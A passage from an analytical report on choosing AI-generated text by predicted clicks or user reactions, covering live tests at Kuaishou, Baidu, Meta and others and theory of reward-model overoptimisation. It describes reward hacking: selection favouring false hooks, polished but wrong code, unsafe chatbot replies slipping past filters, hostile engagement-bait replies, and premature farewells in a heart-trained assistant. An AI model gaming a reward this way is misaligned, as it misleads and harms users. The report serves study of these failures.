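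Even when the system generates the candidates in parallel, the user sees nothing until they are all complete, whereas many chatbots show each word as the model writes it. The first word of a long reply may take many seconds to appear. Emails and push notifications avoid this delay because a company can write and score them in advance.

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, decided against serving best-of-n because it would multiply generation costs and make a live voice service infeasible (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*). The researchers tested it only in simulated conversations, in which one model played the user and another predicted whether that user would return. The predicted return rate rose by 1.0 percentage point with two candidates and by 3.7 points with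 64, and was still rising at 64.

The company then trained its generator to produce the kind of replies that selection favoured, and tested it on real users. Over three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group, next-day retention rose by 2.15 percentage points and seven-day retention by 2.60 points. This shows that the reward was useful, but it doesn't measure the effect of reranking, because the live system wrote only one reply at a time.

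Like Chai, Zhu and colleagues found a better label than the most obvious one. In the simulations, choosing among four candidates by their direct effect on predicted returns raised the return rate by 0.78 points. Choosing by a weighted mix of 26 predictions, including appreciation, insight and complaints, raised it by 1.54 points. The direct predictions were nearly the same for every candidate, presumably because a single reply rarely determines whether someone comes back days later. Predicted reactions in the next few messages distinguished the candidates better.

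The simulation predicts the direction of a live result reasonably well, but not its size. In past comparisons where both the simulation and the live product showed a clear difference, they agreed on its direction 86% of the time. When the simulation showed no clear difference, it predicted the live result no better than chance.

### Kuaishou's push notifications

In Kuaishou's baseline, DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, already wrote the notifications using retrieved material. PushGen uses a much smaller generator, with eight billion parameters, which Bie and colleagues fine-tuned on more than 70,000 past notifications. For each video, it writes candidates in several fixed styles, such as suspense, emotion and practical advice. The reward model compares these with DeepSeek's notification, and Kuaishou sends the one the model predicts will get the most clicks.

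The reward model, trained on small live tests, was right about 74% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 70% to 79% when the test pairs were split into four groups by the difference in their click-through rates.

In the live test, PushGen's text replaced 85.2% of the machine-written notifications by volume, and click-through rate on the replaced notifications rose by 14.08%. Across all notifications of this type, including those written by people, it rose by 4.03%. Daily active users increased by 0.067% overall, and by nearly 0.2% among people who used the app less often. The overall increase equals about 67,000 extra people for every 100 million daily users, which is meaningful for a company of this size. Even so, a large rise in clicks can bring only a small rise in wider use of a product.

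The test does not show how much selection contributed, because Kuaishou introduced the new generator and the reward model together. Before fine-tuning, the reward model rated one of the generator's candidates above DeepSeek's notification for 44% of videos. Fine-tuning clearly made a difference, raising that share to 83%. Testing the new generator with a randomly chosen candidate would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

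The fine-tuning also selected for clicks, since Kuaishou trained only on past notifications with a click-through rate above 0.6% and gave more weight to those with higher rates. The company also excluded notifications if too many viewers left the video quickly, too few watched for long, or at least 1% reacted with strong dislike. These figures could show whether a notification had misled people. But the live results include only clicks and active users, so they don't show whether more people left early or disliked what they found.

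Bie and colleagues measured only the style of the text. Suspense notifications made up about 14% of the generator's wins both before and after fine-tuning. The share of videos for which one won rose from 6% to 11.8% because the generator's candidates won nearly twice as often overall, so the rise may not indicate a move towards clickbait. The comparison concerns fine-tuning, not reranking, and the paper reports no check of whether the notifications matched the videos. Kuaishou did cite invented details as a reason to postpone reinforcement learning.

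### Other live tests from 2025 and 2026

Baidu tested generated headlines on a news feed with more than 100 million daily users and got results similar to Nextdoor's. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* that a fine-tuned generator lowered clicks by 1.5% on its own but raised them by 1.37% with live selection. Baidu used Qwen3-14B, a much more recent model than the ChatGPT that Nextdoor used in 2023, which suggests that Nextdoor's poor results were not only due to the weakness of early models.

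Baidu selected headlines using actual clicks instead of a prediction. Its system showed readers several headlines for the same article, including the original, and kept a running estimate of each one's click-through rate. For each new reader, it drew a random value from the range of plausible rates for each headline and showed the headline with the highest value. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives most of the traffic to headlines that are doing well but keeps trying the uncertain ones. For example, if one headline has 30 clicks from 1,000 views and another has none from 20, the second gets more chances because it could still be better. Baidu stopped testing a headline when it had clearly won or lost against the original, or had used up its share of traffic.

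The full system, which added a personalized selector, raised clicks by 2.57% and time spent reading by 0.87%. Baidu had also trained this version's generator on a reward that included predicted clicks, so the extra gain did not come from selection alone. Chen and colleagues treat the longer reading time as a sign that the headlines were not clickbait. Reading time is a better check than clicks alone, because people who feel misled tend to leave quickly. But total reading time can also rise because people open more articles, and it is weak evidence of whether the headlines were accurate.

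ByteDance found a smaller gain in search advertisements on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Ran and colleagues, 2025) added personalised titles to the pool an existing system chose from, and clicks rose by 1.789%. The researchers filtered out titles with invented claims, though they acknowledged that such titles might appeal more to individual users. Filtering for accuracy may therefore have lost some clicks, but the live test does not show how many.

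Some other live results resemble reranking by clicks but come from different methods. Wang and colleagues got their 1.4% gain at Xiaohongshu by generating 30 headlines per advertisement and showing each user the one most similar to that user's profile. They did not use predicted clicks to choose the headline. Meta ran live tests of the models in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, but it trained those models on the reward.

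The largest gain over human writing comes from Meta's marketing messages. In the 50-email experiment, Lee and colleagues found that the best machine-written email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one. The lead was 46.7% in a test of 13 push notifications and 36.2% in a test of 32 other emails. Comparing only the best messages favours the machine, because it had more entries in the first test (40, against ten from people). The six most-opened emails in that test were all machine-written, but there would be about a 24% chance of that even if both groups were equally good. At most half of the machine-written emails beat the average human one.

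Meta's result therefore depended on testing many candidates on real users. None of the machine-written emails in the reward model's top ten beat the best human one, but its top 30 included five of the six that did. In a simulation based on the results, testing only the top ten never found one that beat the human email, no matter how many people were emailed. A company that tests only the few texts its reward model ranks highest may miss the ones that work best.

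The measured gain from the winner of a live test also tends to be too high, because the version with the best result is often both good and lucky. This effect is known as the winner's curse. *SAGE* (2026) measured it for Ash, a chatbot for which Slingshot AI repeatedly tested new prompts and kept the best one. Over eight rounds, the measured gains added up to a 29.4% increase in next-day retention. After a statistical correction for the winner's curse, the increase was 13.2%, close to the 13.7% that the company saw in its overall figures. Slingshot AI was selecting prompts rather than replies, but any company that tests several versions and reports the winner's result faces the same bias. The bias is smaller when each version reaches many users, as in Meta's tests.

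### When offline scores mislead

Live tests are slow and use up traffic, so companies use offline scores to judge which changes are worth trying. These scores don't always predict live results. At Nextdoor, a 42% higher offline score led to no detectable gain. The mismatch was milder at Kuaishou, which compared two sizes of reward model. The larger model was slightly more accurate on past data (73.77% against 73.58%), but the smaller model's choices earned more clicks in live traffic. The offline difference was probably too small to be meaningful, and relying on it would have led Kuaishou to choose the wrong model.

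Meta has carried out the most thorough check of such scores. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return to an AI assistant within six hours. They used its scores to compare versions of the assistant and checked the predictions against 113 comparisons from eight live experiments. The score clearly favoured one version in 72 comparisons. The live result matched the prediction in 24 of these, went the opposite way in 31, and showed no clear difference in 17.

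All 31 reversals came from comparisons between models of different capability levels. Between models of the same level, the classifier made 40 clear forecasts; 23 were right and none had the wrong direction. Li and colleagues then tested a formula that combined the classifier's score with other facts known in advance, including which model was more capable. It made 75 clear forecasts; 58 were right and again none had the wrong direction. They fixed the formula before the experiments began, so they could not have adjusted it to fit the results.

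These experiments compared whole models and system prompts, not candidates for the same reply. Still, they suggest that a score may rank texts from one generator reasonably well but fail when a company adds texts from another. Nextdoor, Baidu and Kuaishou all compared new text with text from a different source. Nextdoor and Kuaishou had trained their reward models on such comparisons, which may partly explain why their systems worked.

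Scores also become less reliable when a company repeatedly optimises text against them. Before their email test, Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on separate sets of past experiments. They used one to guide ChatGPT-style rewriting of advertisements and the other to check the results. After one round, the average score had risen by 0.32 on the guiding model and 0.36 on the checking model. After three rounds, the gains over the original text had fallen to 0.28 and 0.16. Further rewriting fitted the text to the guiding model's errors, so Meta used only one round in its live tests.

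A test of suggested search queries at Baidu found a similar limit with real users. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) compared predicted and actual gains in click-through rate over seven days for several generators trained in different ways. The predictions were close for a generator with a click-through rate near the baseline, but substantially off for generators far above it. The click predictor had learned from users' responses to the baseline's suggestions, which included few examples with extremely high click-through rates.

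## Why can text get worse while its score keeps rising?

A candidate can get the highest score because it is the best or because the reward model overrated it. Best-of-n selection selects both kinds, and the more candidates a company draws, the more the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. Overrating alone only makes the gain in quality smaller than the scores indicate. Quality falls when the score also favours something that leaves readers worse off, or when the most overrated candidates are the worst ones.

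### The winner's curse

The winner's curse takes its name from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. It inflated the measured gains from Slingshot AI's best-performing prompts, and Khalaf and colleagues point out that it also affects the texts that best-of-n selection picks.

Suppose a generator writes five equally good subject lines, and the reward model's scores for them differ only through random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The top score will be about 0.35 too high on average, even though the line that received it is no better than the others.

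Candidates usually differ in quality too, so part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, then on average

gain in quality = lead in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. When quality and error vary equally, half of the lead is real. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 candidates scores 2.50 above average and its quality is 1.25 above average. The best of 100 scores 3.55 above average and its quality is 1.77 above average. The overstatement has grown from 1.25 to 1.77, but the text has still improved.

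Gao and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind alone can never make quality fall as the score rises, so a fall in quality needs another explanation. But a company whose live gains are well below its offline scores, as Nextdoor's were with five candidates, may be seeing only the winner's curse.

### A decline that needs no errors

Reranking by a score can make text worse even if the score predicts clicks perfectly. Suppose the score and a property such as accuracy are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.2. In a random pair of candidates, the one with the higher score would be less accurate 56% of the time, which is so close to chance that the link is hard to notice.

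With this correlation, each standard deviation of extra score comes with an average loss of 0.2 standard deviations of accuracy. Selection raises the score by the expected maximum of n draws, so

average change in the property = correlation × expected maximum

The loss in accuracy is 0.21 standard deviations with 4 candidates, 0.35 with 16 and 0.50 with 100. If the least accurate tenth of all candidates contained a serious mistake, then with 4 candidates about 14% of winners would contain one, and with 16 about 17% would.

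In this example, accuracy falls from the second candidate onwards, so there is no safe range. An overall rating could hide this loss. If relevance has a correlation of +0.3 with the score and readers weight relevance and accuracy equally, their overall rating rises while accuracy falls.

### A few candidates that fool the reward model

Now suppose that 5% of candidates are false hooks, subject lines that promise something the post does not contain, and that the reward model always scores them above the rest. The system then serves a false hook whenever the generator has written at least one:

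chance of serving a false hook = 1 − 0.95^n

This is 18.5% at n = 4 and 56% at n = 16.

Suppose every hook has a quality of −2. The quality of the other candidates has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 with the score. When no candidate is a hook, the winner's average quality is 0.5 times the expected maximum. The overall average combines the cases with and without a hook.

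| Candidates (n) | Chance of serving a hook | Average quality | Average quality if the generator wrote no hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 30% | −0.13 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 56% | −0.73 | 0.88 |

Quality peaks when the reranker chooses from three candidates. By seven, the text is worse than it would be with no selection, even though the average score keeps rising. Making hooks rarer delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If hooks were 1% of candidates, quality would peak when the reranker chooses from nine.

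*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) derives the same formula for a system that filters out unsafe candidates, then picks the highest scorer among the rest. Here, an unsafe text that gets past the filter and receives a high score corresponds to the false hook. In the paper's example, the average errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink towards zero as such texts become rarer, but with enough candidates the system is still almost certain to serve one. If one candidate in a thousand is such a text, 3,000 candidates give a 95% chance of serving one. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave when there are many candidates.

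They also tested the effect on 714 prompts that try to get harmful replies out of a chatbot. For each prompt, an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 256 replies. One model filtered them for safety, a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed, and a third model judged whether the top-ranked reply was unsafe. The share of top-ranked replies judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. In most cases where the top-ranked reply was unsafe, a safe reply had also passed the filter but scored lower.

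When Wachi and colleagues ranked the same replies with a different reward model, Skywork, the share of top-ranked replies that were unsafe fell to 6.8% at n = 256. The generator, filter and number of candidates were unchanged, so the difference came entirely from how each reward model scored the unsafe replies that passed the filter.

### One turning point or several

All of these outcomes depend on a single curve. Let q(u) be the average true quality of texts at score percentile u. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call this the calibration curve. The winner lands at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so its average quality is

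average quality = ∫ q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Khalaf and colleagues use this relationship to prove a theorem about how quality changes with n. It rests on three assumptions:

- Candidates are independent and their scores never tie, so score percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- True quality has an upper and a lower limit, as ratings on a fixed scale do.
- Stronger selection always favours higher percentiles over lower ones. This holds for best-of-n and for their own variant, Best-of-Poisson.

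They conclude that, as selection gets stronger, average quality can follow only four patterns: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They link these patterns to the two ends of the calibration curve.

| Pattern | A higher score among the lowest scorers means | A higher score among the highest scorers means | Quality as n rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Better text | Better text | Keeps rising |
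| Reward hacking | Better text | Worse text | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Worse text | Better text | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Worse text | Worse text | Falls from the start |

As stated, the theorem is too broad because it allows any calibration curve within the limits. Suppose texts that score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1% have a quality of 1, and all others have a quality of 0. Average quality then rises to 0.61 with three candidates, falls to 0.05 with 45, and rises again to 0.63 with 1,000, so it changes direction twice.

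Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a version that avoids this problem. As the number of candidates n rises, average quality can have fewer turning points than the calibration curve, but not more. If the calibration curve has one peak, average quality therefore has at most one. If quality never falls as the score rises, adding candidates never makes the text worse on average.

The conditions in the table can also predict an initial improvement that a company never sees, because it must draw at least one candidate. Suppose quality rises in a straight line from 0 at the lowest score to 1 at the 30th percentile of scores, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at the highest score. The table classifies this as reward hacking with an initial improvement, but choosing the higher scorer of two texts already lowers average quality, because most of the curve slopes downwards.

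### The hacking threshold

Where quality rises and then falls, Khalaf and colleagues call the amount of selection at the peak the *hacking threshold*. For best-of-n, it is the value of n that solves

∫ q(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

The middle factor is negative below percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 5, slightly stronger selection therefore moves probability from texts below the 82nd percentile to texts above it. At the threshold, this shift leaves average quality unchanged. Solving the equation requires quality ratings for a sample of scored texts, which cannot be obtained from click data.

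In the toy example, a text whose score is at percentile u (written as a fraction) has quality q(u) proportional to u^12·(1 − u), so quality peaks at the 92nd percentile of the score. On a scale where that peak is 1, the average quality of the highest-scoring candidate rises from 0.19 with one candidate to 0.68 with 12 or 13, then falls to 0.27 with 100.

The effect of one extra candidate explains where the threshold lies. A new candidate changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that the effect of adding one to n candidates depends mainly on how quality changes with score around the n/(n+1) percentile of scores. A fifth candidate helps if quality is still rising around the 80th percentile, and a hundredth helps if it is still rising around the 99th. A flaw confined to the top 1% of scores can change average quality by at most 4% of its full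 range with 4 candidates, but by up to 63% with 100. A company that tests its system with a few candidates and then draws many more may therefore meet flaws that the test did not reveal.

### Why very large errors matter

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but can be more common under others, which affects how reliably a very high score indicates quality.

Suppose half of all candidates are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. Each candidate's score is its quality plus a random error. A text that scores 6 is therefore either good with an error of 5 or bad with an error of 6. The table gives the chance that it is good under three kinds of error, each with a scale of 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

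| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 73% | 55% |

If scoring errors are normally distributed, an error of 6 is about 245 times less likely than an error of 5, so a text with a very high score is almost certainly good. If they follow a Laplace distribution, each extra unit of error is 2.7 times less likely than the last, so a higher score adds no further evidence that the text is good. If they are heavy-tailed, an error of 20 is only about 1.2 times less likely than an error of 19, so a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error and is little evidence of the text's quality.

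Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that when quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it, the effect of increasing n in best-of-n depends on how the errors are distributed. As n grows, quality approaches the best possible level with normal errors and a plateau with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of unselected text. In the example above, quality in the heavy-tailed case peaks at 11 candidates.

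A more accurate reward model delays this decline but does not prevent it. In simulations with slightly heavier tails, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from 12 candidates to 32. Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors among normal ones causes the same decline once n is large enough. Compressing the scores into a range such as 0 to 1 does not help, because best-of-n depends only on their order.

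Normally distributed errors can also cause a decline if they are larger for bad texts than for good ones. In simulations of this, quality peaked at 4 to 32 candidates in four of six cases, and in the worst case it ended up lower than with a random pick. One of the failing reward models still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. As in the false-hook example, the texts with the most inflated scores are among the worst.

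*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence. Loosening the penalty lets the best generator reach any level of quality if errors in the reward are light-tailed, but with heavy-tailed errors some generators earn an arbitrarily high reward while writing no better than the starting model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

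Kwa and colleagues examined existing reward models and found that their errors looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but they warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice.

### Experiments with a stand-in for readers

Measuring true quality at large n takes many human ratings. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and treating its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then used them to select replies from a GPT-3 generator. As n grew, the selected replies' scores from the large model rose at first and later fell, while their scores from the small models kept rising.

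They fitted the results for best-of-n with the curve

gain in quality = d·(α − β·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The peak is at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The peak's position is very sensitive to β because n grows exponentially with KL divergence. Quality would peak at about 1,400 candidates if β were a fifth of α, but at about 25 if β were a third of α.

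At first, quality rises, but by less than the scores do. Gao and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the winner's curse, and they attribute the later fall in quality mainly to text that is unfamiliar to the reward model. Selection favors texts unlike those the model was trained on, and the rules it learned no longer hold for them. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

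Larger reward models had a smaller β, so strong selection with them harmed text quality less. Reward models of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger generator gained less from selection than a smaller one, but the quality of its text peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

These results show how well a small reward model imitates a large one. The experiment cannot detect whether the large model's scores differ from what people want. For a company that selects text by clicks, this is like testing how well the score predicts clicks, which gives little evidence about whether clicks reflect quality.

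Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer and larger models. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of readers and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to select outputs, with n up to 8,192. They trained the selecting models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest quality that selection reached at each training size. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the peak slightly less than going from 1,000 to 10,000.

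The fit was excellent, but the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and for the smallest reward model the difference was not statistically significant. The data firmly rule out faster growth, such as growth proportional to the number of comparisons or its square root.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on what selection can achieve. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

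σ·√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of texts in the data that are relevant to a new request. Once K exceeds the second quantity, further selection cannot raise this limit, because the training data contain too little information about which texts are best.

Nextdoor had about 50,000 examples. It drew five candidates, which gives a KL divergence of 0.81 nats. Even if only one text in a thousand were relevant to a new post, the second quantity would be 4.6. On this simplified model, the number of candidates was a much tighter constraint than the amount of data. The calculation applies only to what the labels measure, which for Nextdoor was clicks.

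Khalaf and colleagues found much less regular results with very small reward models (44 million parameters), which selected from 12,600 replies generated by Pythia for each prompt. A larger reward model again judged quality in place of readers. Quality peaked and then fell in some runs, fell from the start in others, and in a few stayed flat or declined before recovering at large n. The rise-and-fall pattern was clearer when the reward model had less training data, or when a quarter of its labels were wrong. The runs differed in training data, label noise and random seed, so one test of one reward model may not predict how a retrained version will behave.

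### Tests on maths, code and other tasks

In October 2026, Gui, Shao and colleagues tested whether quality starts to fall on tasks where a program can check the answer. True quality on these tasks is correctness, so the results do not depend on a stand-in for readers.

In the first set of tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and 1,319 school maths problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question shown and once without it. Only one of the 16 combinations showed a statistically clear fall in quality. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored competition answers without the question, accuracy was highest when it chose from 4 answers and 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 256.

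The original test presented the answer as if it were the user's message, and this unusual format, rather than the missing question, may have disrupted the reward model's scoring. When the researchers kept the normal chat format and replaced the question with a note saying that it had been omitted, there was no longer a clear fall. A company could cause the same kind of failure by giving its reward model text in a different layout from the training data.

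The second set of tests used public data on mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. Each question had 32 answers, scored by 13 trained reward models, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than the average answer. All six exceptions were in code, and the table lists the four with statistically clear losses. A best n of 1 means that any selection made the code worse.

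| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Loss in accuracy by n = 32, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |

Even Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, gave high scores to some wrong programs. These programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, were more likely to parse without errors, and more often came with documentation and an explanation, but they were less likely to include examples or checks of the result. The study does not establish that these features caused the high scores.

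A fall in quality was therefore uncommon in these tests, but where it occurred it began at two or three candidates, so the small n that Chai and Nextdoor used does not guarantee that quality will hold. A better warning sign is how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. All four models in the table did about as well as guessing, or worse, and this measure identified the risky combinations about as well as the researchers' measure of quality among the top scorers.

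A reward model trained on clicks could easily do no better than chance at ranking accurate texts above inaccurate ones, however well it predicts clicks. A company can test this by having people fact-check a few hundred pairs of candidate texts and counting how often the more accurate text scores higher.

Such a check applies only to the generator that wrote the candidates. The code answers that the reward model Eurus scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but about 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. Changing the generator can therefore turn a helpful reward model into a harmful one.

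## Do chat replies chosen for users' reactions serve users better?

Companies train reward models to predict whether users will react to a chatbot's reply by writing back, tapping a heart or a thumbs-up, or returning the next day. Meta and OpenAI have published the most detailed accounts of the results. Their systems train the language model on selected replies or directly on the reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about reranking.

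### Reranking by predicted reactions

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller experiment that did test reranking alone. It used BlenderBot, a Meta research chatbot with about three billion parameters. At each turn BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies, and a reward model picked one. The researchers trained several reward models on the same 3.1 million chatbot messages from real conversations, each to predict a different user reaction. One predicted whether the user would write back at all, another whether the user's answer would be at least 20 words long, and another whether it would be joyful and at least five words long.

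Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. GPT-3.5 checked the replies for faults, and its labels matched the researchers' labels more than 90% of the time. In the table, a preference of +12 means the percentage of comparisons the selected replies won was 12 points higher than the percentage they lost.

| Reply chosen | Crowdworkers' preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
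|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's usual reply | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Most probable of 20 | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Likeliest to get any answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Likeliest to get a long answer | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Likeliest to get a joyful answer | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Selecting replies to get any answer from users made them more controversial and more hostile, and crowdworkers liked them no better than the usual replies. Selecting replies to elicit joy halved the share that were controversial, and crowdworkers preferred the selected replies. The generator and the number of candidates were the same both times, so the difference came from which user reaction was selected for.

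Pang and colleagues suggest that a provocative reply gets an answer because the user wants to object. They did not test this, but it would fit the results at Chai, where selecting for replies that users answer produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Crowdworkers preferred the replies selected for long answers by the widest margin, but this method picked unfriendly replies as often as selecting for any answer did.

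The published shares are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 replies per method. With that many, the fall in controversial replies to 8.5% is fairly clear, but the rise to 24.5% is borderline. BlenderBot was also weak by current standards, and a newer chatbot would probably write fewer hostile candidates for a reward model to rank.

### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a much larger test on Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant. Users can add a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Meta combined a reward model that predicts these "love" reactions with two others that score helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgements. During training, the generator wrote four replies to each prompt, and the system selected one and updated the generator on it.

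Meta trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, with the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. It then assigned each user at random to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
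| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart score predicted the live results fairly well. It rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. So if the training harmed users, the problem was mostly what hearts measure rather than how well the model predicted them.

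Meta describes the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for Bradley-Terry scores. On the formula's usual scale, the version without hearts would win about 56% of comparisons with the most heavily trained version, a gap of 0.25, and 52% with the middle version. The loss is real but modest. It was measured with a reward model's scores, and Meta did not ask the users in the test how helpful they found the replies.

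The goodbyes arise because users often leave a heart to close a conversation that has gone well. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The farewell may not be the reason for the heart, since both tend to appear at the end of a good conversation. But the reward model learns only that the two occur together, so it can give a farewell a high score at any point, and a generator trained on that score learns to end conversations early.

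The labels contain very little that could correct this, because a premature goodbye gets no heart and neither do 99.9% of all replies. In one of Meta's examples, a user greets the assistant partway through a conversation, and the assistant replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish and gets a new farewell at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the version trained without them.

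However, goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" grew by about two percentage points. Even if each extra farewell received hearts at twice the average rate, that would account for only about 2 points of the 28% increase. Most of the gain probably came from tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone may be part of what people want.

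A reranker with the same reward model would favour farewells for the same reason. Serving the best of four replies from the version without hearts could raise the share containing "bye" to at most 2.9%, about the share that training produced, and would reach that limit only if the reward model always ranked farewells first.

### The case for using reactions

Companies usually train reward models on comparisons by paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Meta argues that these guidelines reflect researchers' priorities, while chatbot users have many different goals. Users react during their own conversations, and their reactions can reveal preferences missing from the guidelines, such as a liking for warmth.

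Meta's main evidence that hearts reflect more than a passing mood is that they correlate with retention. Meta compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active between days 8 and 14, adjusting for how much they had used the assistant. When hearts made up ten percentage points more of a user's feedback, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds.

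This link does not show that causing more hearts would make more people stay, because someone who already likes the assistant will both give more hearts and come back. The 28% increase was also small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies, or 0.028 percentage points. If hearts did cause people to stay, and if the ratio in Meta's analysis is the share of replies with a heart, that rise would improve the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. Meta published no retention results from the live test.

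Meta also checked the heart model against ten earlier versions of its chatbot. Each version's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with its live heart rate. A company can use such a model to predict when a new version will please users less. But Meta had not trained those versions to earn hearts, so the check provides little evidence about replies that a system selects for their heart score.

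Some user reactions are better grounds for choosing replies than others. Pang and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred replies chosen to draw joyful answers from users, so a label based on users' behaviour can agree with outside judges. Chai's retention results suggest that complaints may be more reliable than praise, and OpenAI considers a thumbs-down usually a sign that something went wrong.

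### Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

In a later project, Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the main reward. For each new version, Meta generated several replies to recent user messages, trained the model on the highest-scoring ones, and later used reinforcement learning. It used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select the training replies.

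Meta launched the characters publicly in July 2024 and tested eight further versions on users for a week each. It measured *breadth*, the average share of days on which a user engaged, and *depth*, the amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Six of the eight versions improved both measures, although the paper counts seven. Version 8 improved depth but had a small, statistically unclear fall in breadth, and version 12 improved breadth but lost depth.

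The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, from version 14, and 19.4% in depth, from version 13. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better text. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10 began adding them without a request.

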